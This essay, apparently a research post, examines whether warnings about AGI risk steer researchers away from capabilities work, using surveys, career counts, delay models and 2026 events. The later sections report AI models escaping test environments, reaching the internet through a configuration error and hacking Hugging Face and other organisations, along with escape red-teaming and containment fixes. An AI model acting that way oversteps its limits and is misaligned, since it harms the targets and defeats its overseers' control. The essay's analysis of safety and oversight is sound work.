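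Other critics of Ngo think the companies' origins made things safer. One says that Anthropic has done more alignment research than the company that would otherwise have taken its place, and that Anthropic would probably support efforts to pause. Another had expected AGI to come from finance or from companies with no interest in the danger, and thinks OpenAI and DeepMind are a clear improvement. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee who disclosed his financial interest in the company, made a similar case for Altman. He thought Altman's safety record was far from perfect but much better than someone else's would probably have been.

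These comparisons are hard to check because nobody can observe the companies that would have existed instead. A founder's fears are also a weak guide to how much safety research his company will do. Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, but *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* calls xAI's safety framework primitive. Another commenter gives Soares's answer that the benefits would have come later anyway, after more serial time for research.

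### Warning people or helping them build?

In 2025, Wei Dai returned to his old criticism of MIRI's plan to build a safe AGI itself, and suggested that the plan had helped start the AGI race. A reply distinguishes between trying to build a safe AGI and publicising the danger. MIRI could have worked on its own AGI without giving talks or meeting investors, or given the same talks with no plan to build anything.

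The reply is that the plan itself probably did little to start the race. Hassabis had no obvious reason to fear that MIRI would beat him to AGI, and DeepMind took a completely different technical approach. Publicity is a more plausible cause, since it made more people think about how powerful AGI could be. But it also brought people into alignment research, and its defender thinks people should generally be told when their lives are in danger.

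Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and Tallinn's investment in Anthropic all directly helped people who were building AGI. The effects of this help are much easier to trace than those of a book or a talk, and people could have warned the public without giving it. Someone who regrets how these companies began therefore has a stronger case against helping founders than against speaking openly about the danger.

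Warnings may also have prevented some companies from starting, but those cases are hard to see. A member of ACS, a small alignment research group, gave an example in a reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models could do more if they had space to write out their reasoning and better software around them. It didn't publish these ideas because they seemed likely to advance capabilities, and it went back to theory. The group then had trouble raising money and keeping its staff, whereas publishing might have made its members richer and better known. Nobody has counted how many other people made the same choice, or how many would have founded an AI company if they had never heard that AGI was dangerous.

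## What surveys and career data show about where researchers go

Finding out whether warnings about AGI keep people out of AI would require comparing the jobs held a few years later by people who heard the warnings and similar people who didn't. The comparison group is needed because people who go to a talk about AI and extinction are already unusual. If many of them end up in safety research, they might have done so without the talk.

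The study would also have to be large. Suppose that 5% of computer science students normally go into capabilities work, and that hearing the warnings cuts this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, researchers would need:

students per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

That is more than 13,000 students in all. If the warnings had a much bigger effect and cut the share from 20% to 10%, about 200 students per group would be enough.

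Safety training programmes could run an easier test because they turn away most applicants. One bootcamp accepted about 30 of 500. Applicants who were narrowly accepted are probably similar to those narrowly rejected, so comparing their later jobs would show the effect of the training. The comparison wouldn't measure the effect of warnings about AI risk, since nearly everyone who applies has already heard them.

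The main surveys and career counts fall well short of either design. Most measure either opinions or jobs, not both, and none has a comparison group.

### Do warnings change minds?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested whether a single talk changes people's beliefs. In March 2026, Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised questions and objections. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the talk.

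On average, participants first put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5%, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, and afterwards put it at 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

Kestin and Soares point out that people who had just heard the talk may have felt some pressure to report more concern. They also did not ask these people about their careers, and only 13 of the 89 were students or postdoctoral researchers, who have the most career decisions ahead of them.

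In 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, discussed the main arguments for AI risk with them, and contacted them again five or six months later. By then, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work, which could mean reading a few papers or changing fields. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their minds anyway.

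### How many people work on safety?

The most detailed count, from 2025, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. Longterm Wiki uses the same figures. The person who made the count listed about 70 technical organisations and estimated the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The same person's 2022 estimate was 300 technical researchers and 100 others.

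Technical research doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year, though some of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations. The total is probably too low, because the count covers dedicated safety teams and misses people who spend only part of their time on safety. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people", which includes more researchers at universities and large AI companies.

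Counts of papers cover more of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The model labeled 2,328 of them as safety research. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't taken place yet.

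Other AI research also grew. In 2019, nine of roughly 3,000 papers were about safety. In 2026, 999 were, out of an implied total of about 12,000, which leaves around 11,000 on other topics. Safety research grew much faster in percentage terms, but the increase in other papers per year was about eight times as large.

The topics of the safety papers also bear on the complaint that fear of AGI sends people into abstract mathematics:

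| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to do what people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 9% |
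| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | Study idealised reasoning agents | 27 | 1% |
| Other topics | | 240 | 10% |

Agent foundations is a tiny part of this research. Its real share of safety work is higher, since the count leaves out forum posts and preprints, which people in that field often write. Even so, the other rows of the table suggest that warnings did not send most worried researchers into mathematics.

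Most people now writing safety papers may not have come through the community that warns about AGI risk. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with full text available did, or 16%. The search misses about a tenth of such links, too few to change the overall result. Some authors without such links may have read Soares or Bostrom and moved into safety on their own. Others may have found that language models raise interesting problems, or that companies will pay people to solve them.

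The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety. Its newest table, *AI safety*, shows that American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language safety articles between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese organisations to 6,772. The American total grew by 66% over the period and the Chinese total by 365%. An earlier update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's first count was also 2%, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

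ETO counts an article as AI safety research if it is mainly about making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects (*How we define AI safety*). That definition covers a lot of ordinary engineering. Bosch, which makes car parts, has 93 safety articles, more than the chipmaker Nvidia, while OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the top ten companies. ETO's 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people study the loss of control over AGI.

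*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge, from titles alone, how much of the research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerns safety. It concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from what it published around 2023. But the analysis gives a short blog post the same weight as a major paper, and companies choose what to publish, so it is weak evidence of how many of their employees work on safety.

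### What AI researchers believe

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the results.

On average, researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

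AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of people replied. The survey therefore establishes that roughly 760 of the people invited, or 4%, put the chance at 10% or more. The true share is probably much higher, but nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered. If worried researchers were more likely to answer a survey about AI risk, 51% is too high. Staff at the leading AI companies, whose career choices matter most, are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

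Critics have also questioned the survey's wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asks about extinction in several ways and that the answers were similar in 2023. But wording can matter a great deal in other parts of the survey. In the fourth round, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date by which every occupation could be automated was 2098.

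In the 2023 survey round, 70% of researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016, and a third wanted a much higher one, according to AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results in full. In a smaller survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, almost 40% wanted companies to slow work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that work. With so few respondents, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

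### The gap between opinions and careers

Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, yet about 92% of the conference papers in 2026 were on topics other than safety. The people surveyed and the people who wrote the papers aren't identical groups, but the gap is large enough that many researchers must be worried about AI and still work on parts of it other than safety.

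Researchers who worry about AI risk could have good reasons to stay in their jobs. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. A researcher who expects large benefits may see no reason to quit over a risk that she thinks her own work hardly affects. She may also want governments to fund more safety research without wanting to do it herself.

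The general public shows a similar gap. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of the respondents who had used a chatbot, 85% found it at least somewhat helpful.

Surveys of AI researchers also leave out the people most relevant to the argument about withdrawal. AI Impacts invites only researchers who have recently published AI papers, which excludes a student who heard the warnings in 2020 and became an epidemiologist, as well as someone who left AI and stopped publishing. Growing concern among the researchers who remain therefore doesn't show whether the warnings drove away many people or hardly anyone.

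### Where safety trainees go

MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced safety researchers for several weeks, is the best-documented route into AI safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that MATS led 48 of the conference papers on safety, more than any other organisation.

In 2025, MATS used LinkedIn and personal websites to look up most of the people who had finished its programme before that year. About 80% were working on AI safety and about 10% on capabilities. The rest were studying or had gone into fields such as teaching, consulting and finance. Only about half a dozen of those working on capabilities were at frontier companies. Among those working on safety, roughly a third were at nonprofits and a quarter at for-profit companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

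An earlier survey found a smaller share working on capabilities. Of the 72 former participants who described their jobs in 2024, only one reported doing such work. Some people may have changed jobs between the two counts. But fewer than half of the programme's graduates answered the survey, and those who went on to build stronger models may have been reluctant to tell a safety programme. Looking people up avoids this problem, though someone still has to judge whether a job title like "research engineer" means safety or capabilities.

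If the 10% figure is about right, MATS sends roughly eight people into safety for each one who goes into capabilities. MATS may still not reduce risk, because a few very productive capabilities researchers could have a disproportionate effect, and some safety research advances capabilities. The ratio also doesn't measure how much MATS changes careers, since the programme selects skilled people who already want to work on safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway.

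BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, reaches people at an earlier stage. Longterm Wiki reports that 37% of its 2022 participants later worked full-time in the field, compared with about 5% beforehand according to BlueDot's own analysis. The course may not have caused all of the increase, because people often take a course when they are already planning to change careers, and the number of safety jobs grew quickly over the same years. To measure the course's effect, BlueDot would need to know what happened to similar people who never took it.

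### What career advisers tell people

Someone deciding whether to work at an AI company may well consult 80,000 Hours. Its advice has come to distinguish more carefully between jobs, but has never been a simple yes or no. In 2022, it asked 22 people with relevant experience whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. It published ten of the answers anonymously, and they differed sharply. Its own article the next year took the middle position described earlier.

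This position became harder to defend in 2024, when several leading safety researchers left OpenAI. That July, a member of LessWrong's staff called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs, arguing that they could do good even if the company as a whole behaved badly. In 2025, 80,000 Hours made the risks from AGI its main focus.

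People who follow this advice would avoid most capabilities jobs but still apply to frontier companies. The advice in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* would keep them out of those companies. An adviser's influence on where people work therefore depends on which message readers take away, and some might remember only that AI is the most important technology of the century. Neither 80,000 Hours' readership nor the growth of the field shows which message readers remember.

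### People who left, and people who stayed

The clearest evidence that warnings can move someone out of capabilities work comes from individual cases. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. SmarterArticles reports that he resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. He left before his Anthropic equity had vested, so he probably gave up a lot of money, which makes his stated reason more believable.

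Most of the other well-known departures did not remove an engineer from capabilities work. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. If anything, departures like these leave a company with fewer people who worry about AGI, which is what *I Would Have Solved Alignment* warns about.

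The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Nanda and Ladish have much the same fear but made opposite choices, so how much someone fears the risk doesn't predict whether they will leave.

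These interviews can't show how common either choice is. Palisade found people through its own contacts, interviewed a disproportionate number from safety teams, and acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. Employees who stay also have reasons to see their work as helpful. Mary Phuong, another DeepMind researcher in the series, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

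Deterrence is even harder to detect when it happens earlier, because a resignation from Anthropic can make the news but nobody reports on a student who chooses a doctorate in chemistry instead of AI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* describes people who made choices like this, and a few researchers have written online about holding back results, but such accounts could come from only a handful of people.

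Some people want more would-be researchers to be deterred. One LessWrong commenter argues that companies can't tell in advance which few dozen or few hundred researchers will make important discoveries, so they have to train and employ thousands, and that warning talented young people not to get that training would shrink the supply. The commenter also thinks that most people in alignment careers do more harm than good, because companies can use whatever those people find. Critics of withdrawal complain about this attitude, but the comment isn't evidence that warnings actually deter students.

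### Pay and hiring

Whatever effect safety warnings have on researchers, high pay is a very strong reason to join AI companies. In June 2025, Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Hardly anyone receives an offer like that, but ordinary research jobs at AI companies also pay far more than universities or nonprofits can.

OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or almost 80% a year. The roughly 2,700 people it added outnumber the 1,100 that the 2025 count found in all of AI safety. Warnings about risk haven't stopped OpenAI from hiring, but they may have led it to hire different people or pay more for the same ones.

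Totals like these can't show how many people the warnings deterred. Suppose the warnings had kept another 300 people out of capabilities work, half as many as the 2025 count found in technical safety research. AI employs hundreds of thousands of researchers and engineers, so those 300 would be around 0.1% of them, too few to notice in any hiring figure. Their absence could still matter a great deal if they were among the best. One person who wants to persuade capabilities researchers to change fields guesses that fewer than 1,000 people are responsible for most of the general progress, and losing 300 of those people would be noticeable.

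Comparing the years before and after a famous warning doesn't solve the problem either, because interest in AI, public fear of it and the number of well-paid jobs all rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. A student who entered the field in 2023 may have been drawn by the warnings, the money or a fascination with ChatGPT. Recruiters at AI companies probably know more than anyone about the people who turned down offers, since some candidates explain why, but the companies keep those explanations private.

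## What changes when worried researchers stay out of capabilities work

If worried researchers stay out of capabilities work, AGI should arrive somewhat later, and the people who build it should be less worried about it on average. Soares wants the delay, while *I Would Have Solved Alignment* warns about the change in who builds AGI. A company's hiring records might show how many people turned down capabilities jobs because they feared AGI, but not what difference their refusals made.

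### How long is the delay?

Suppose that AGI is five years away and that 5% of capabilities researchers leave for good. Progress would probably slow by less than 5%, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and those who remain would keep the most promising projects going. One simple assumption is that the speed of progress grows with the square root of research labour, so four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With 95% of the labour left:

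speed = √0.95 ≈ 0.975 of the original speed

time to AGI = 5 / 0.975 ≈ 5.13 years

The delay is 0.13 years, or about 47 days.

That assumes nobody fills the empty posts. If equally good people replace four in five of the leavers, the field loses only 1% of its labour. Progress then runs at √0.99 ≈ 0.995 of its original speed, so AGI takes 5.025 years instead of 5, a delay of about 9 days. Replacements only count if they come from outside capabilities work, because hiring a rival's engineer moves the vacancy to the rival.

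These inputs are illustrative, and other reasonable choices change the answer a lot:

| Assumption | Delay if nobody replaces the leavers | Delay if four in five are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, AGI five years away | 47 days | 9 days |
| AGI one year away | 9 days | 2 days |
| AGI twenty years away | 190 days | 37 days |
| Leavers twice as productive as average, replacements only average | 99 days | 57 days |
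| Computing power sets most of the pace | 19 days | 4 days |

Rare talent matters most when companies try to replace the people who leave. If the leavers are twice as productive as the average researcher, they make up 5% of the workforce but do 10% of the work, and average replacements restore only four of those ten percentage points. The delay with replacement is then six times as long as in the basic case. A person with an idea that nobody else would have had for a year could matter even more.

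The last row covers a field in which researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. When someone leaves, the others each get a little more computing power, so the field slows down less. The row assumes that speed grows with the fifth root of labour instead of the square root. AI systems that do research could also make a departure matter less. METR's researchers believe that help from AI explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, human researchers now supply a smaller share of the labour, although the few who direct the AI systems may be harder to replace than before.

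A single researcher who leaves capabilities work delays AGI very little. If 20,000 people do this work, an average researcher who leaves and isn't replaced delays AGI by about an hour. One who does a thousandth of all the work delays it by nearly a day.

### Warning young people off

Some people, like the LessWrong commenter mentioned earlier, hope to get a longer delay by discouraging students before they enter the field.

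Warning students away from the field slows AGI only gradually. If a tenth of the workforce retires or leaves each year and warnings cut the number of newcomers by 5%, the field has 0.5% fewer researchers after one year and 2.5% fewer after five. Under the square-root assumption, an AGI that was five years away arrives about 12 days late. If the field is growing quickly, newcomers soon make up most of it and the delay is closer to 47 days. But if the students would have spent those five years on a doctorate, warning them now hardly delays AGI at all. Delay is therefore a weak reason to warn students off for someone who expects AGI in 2027, but a much better one for someone who expects it in 2050.

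### What leaves with the worried researchers

Hiring replacements does much less to restore the share of worried staff than to reduce the delay caused by departures. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers worry about AGI and five of them leave. If the company hires nobody, 15 of the remaining 95 are worried, or 16%. If it hires four people who aren't worried, the share is 15 of 99, or 15%. The new hires remove four-fifths of the delay but don't reverse any of the drop in concern. The share stays near 20% only if the new hires are as worried as the five who left, and in that case the departures have changed very little about either the pace of work or the level of concern.

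At the invented rate of two percentage points of risk per year, a 47-day delay cuts risk by about 0.26 points and a 9-day delay by about 0.05. Withdrawal on this scale is worthwhile only if losing a quarter of the worried staff adds less risk than the delay removes.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that the loss does far more harm than this. Companies that worry about AGI pay for alignment research, and when the essay appeared, more qualified people wanted to do that research than there were jobs. If the worried capabilities researchers left, many of those jobs would disappear. The remaining alignment researchers would have less computing power, no access to the newest models and less practical knowledge of how companies build them.

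The essay's warning that governments will hear only from unworried experts assumes that fame determines which experts they hear. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk listed researchers famous for advancing AI at the top of its signatories, ahead of Yudkowsky. If worried students avoid capabilities work, the next generation of famous researchers will be people who weren't worried.

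*I Would Have Solved Alignment* drew many objections on this point. One commenter thinks people trust Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio about the danger because neither works for a leading AI company, and that the field would look less trustworthy if most of its members were paid by such companies. The essay's author replies that Russell and Bengio earned their reputations by publishing AI research. The commenter accepts that discouraging such research could matter in principle, but thinks it would take decades to have a large effect, and he expects AGI sooner.

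Another reader compares the AI companies to Shell. An employee who joins an oil company to push for renewable energy may achieve something, but she also helps the company look responsible while it keeps drilling. A well-funded safety department could make an AI company look responsible in the same way. The reader is sceptical of change from within but knows of no strong evidence either way.

Two commenters also disagree about what alignment research needs. One thinks the best work is theoretical, so little is lost if worried researchers stay out of capabilities work. He argues that if he is wrong and people follow his advice, alignment slows down, but capabilities slow down more. If he is right and they ignore him, they speed up AGI in return for research that wasn't very useful. The other commenter, an engineer, replies that solving alignment isn't enough, because all the leading companies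 also have to adopt the solution. He is certain that a small group that avoids talking to anyone can't make that happen.

### Rules or individual cases

In a post that *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes, Soares calls it "highly anti-social" to push the frontier of AI capabilities with current methods. He asks people who do this directly and for its own sake to stop, but exempts those who advance capabilities as a regretted side effect of alignment research.

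Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, wants people to judge each case separately. He agrees that nearly all the downsides it describes are real, but says each comes with a benefit. For example, a company without worried researchers would employ fewer people who care about the danger, but it would also make less progress. He doubts that alignment research needs the newest models as much as the essay assumes. But he thinks company money for alignment is valuable, because philanthropists weren't providing enough.

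The essay's author replied that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. He thinks people fear making things worse more than they hope to make them better, and that they feel responsible for harm if they act but not if they stay away. Byrnes called this a really bad plan, because some actions hasten AGI insignificantly and bring a large benefit, while others hasten it a lot for almost no benefit, and people who ignore timelines can't tell the two apart.

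Byrnes is right about this, and the author's list of biases leaves out the pull of money and prestige that Conjecture warned about. An engineer who judges case by case must be honest with herself about that pull for years, whereas she can follow Soares's request without trusting her own judgement of each project. The disadvantage is that the request applies equally to an engineer whose work hastens AGI by an hour and to one who could persuade her company to delay a dangerous model.

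### The employees' letter

Many people working at AI companies in 2026 feared what they were building, and their actions give some evidence of what such people can do from inside. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

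*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, guessed that the signers were 8–10% of everyone working at frontier companies. Mowshowitz quotes her post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Many of the signatories lead the work that makes models stronger. They include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's Shengjia Zhao. This supports the essay's point about credibility, because a letter from people who had all left AI to study logic or epidemiology would have attracted much less attention. Soares could answer that the letter was necessary because of the work these people do.

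The letter asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown, which made it easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about much. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing.

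Expert concern has had little effect on governments so far. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of rival companies supported him within hours. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. But at the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to get rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Expert concern may be necessary for regulation, as *I Would Have Solved Alignment* claims, but it wasn't sufficient in 2026.

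### The pauses

The companies' own decisions are a more direct test. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back several times:

| When | What the company did | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | Its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |
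| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers had raised safety concerns |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

OpenAI's first two pauses came soon after its own failures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

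During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes. This work was useful, but it was mostly about containing the models, which is quicker than finding out why they tried to get out.

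The shelved release is better evidence that worried employees matter. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers voiced. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. A team that wasn't worried might have noticed the same behaviour and released the model with a warning. But OpenAI had just spent two months explaining its agents' attacks to the public, and any company in that position would have had commercial reasons to avoid another attack.

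*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic delayed to hold itself to a higher standard, not in response to an incident. He says it did so although American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. If the transfers last, they may slow capabilities work for longer than the delay does. They also do roughly what advocates of withdrawal want, except that the engineers stay at the company.

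Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it begins. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in a share prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The prospectus said the reason was to protect the model from theft, which a company might want to do for commercial reasons even if nobody there feared AGI.

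### How much did the pauses slow things down?

Anthropic kept releasing products during the delay. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Smaller research projects also continued.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all work had stopped for the six weeks, the other 46 weeks at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic would still advance 77% more in the year than it had the year before.

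Suppose that four equal companies do all the capabilities research and share what they learn. If one of them stops completely for six weeks, the field has three-quarters of its labour and, under the square-root assumption, works at √0.75 ≈ 0.87 of its usual speed. AGI then arrives about six days later, compared with 9 days later if the field permanently loses 5% of its researchers and four in five are replaced. If all four companies stop together, AGI arrives the full 42 days later. Separate pauses therefore delay AGI only a little, which is a good argument for the coordination that the employees' letter requested.

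They can still reduce risk in other ways. A week of delay may reduce risk much more than usual if OpenAI uses it to repair its containment before training a stronger model. The two-point rate used for the student doesn't account for this difference because it is the same for every lost year.

### Insiders or incidents?

It is hard to give Anthropic's worried leaders all the credit for delaying a training run while rivals were close behind. Nine months earlier, in February 2026, the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

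Much the same people ran Anthropic in both months, and they had been worried about AGI since they founded it, so their worry alone can't explain the change. By November, models were more capable, Anthropic had admitted that its own systems had hacked three organisations, and the public was paying far more attention. These developments could have led them to a different decision.

Press attention also affected what companies disclosed. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May, but Google didn't report this until September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Google employed prominent signatories of the July letter too, so having worried people on staff didn't guarantee quick disclosure.

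But insiders create some of the public pressure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a growing gap between what the models could do and how well people could control them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Mills's article gave the public information that only people inside the companies had, though it can't have caused Anthropic's delay, which was already in the October prospectus.

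Most plausibly, incidents largely determined when the companies slowed down in 2026, while worried employees affected what the companies did next. OpenAI invited METR to examine the Hugging Face attack, though it could have investigated entirely in private. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was one of the people who worked with METR. Nobody can repeat the year without worried employees to measure how much they mattered.

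### The limits of influence from inside

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and a third safety researcher, Mikita Balesni. All three had been closely involved in the employees' letter, the METR investigation and efforts to keep models' reasoning readable, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they had also warned about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand.

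OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denies that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders and most of OpenAI's staff can't tell who is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* argues that this matters because other employees may soon have to decide whether to raise concerns. If they think they could lose their jobs for speaking up, some will keep quiet even if OpenAI is telling the truth. A company can therefore hear fewer concerns even when it employs just as many worried people as before.

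Job applicants can sometimes speak more freely. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz likes this but notes that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about the practice to seem a good fit. Amodei also has an obvious interest in believing that hiring talented people away from his rivals makes the world safer.

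If he is right, a worried researcher can have some influence without taking a capabilities job. She can apply, turn down the offer, and tell the company what would have changed her mind. This works only if the company wanted to hire her, so it is more useful to a sought-after engineer than to a first-year student. A student who quietly switches to epidemiology gives the companies no reason to change, because they never learn that they lost her.
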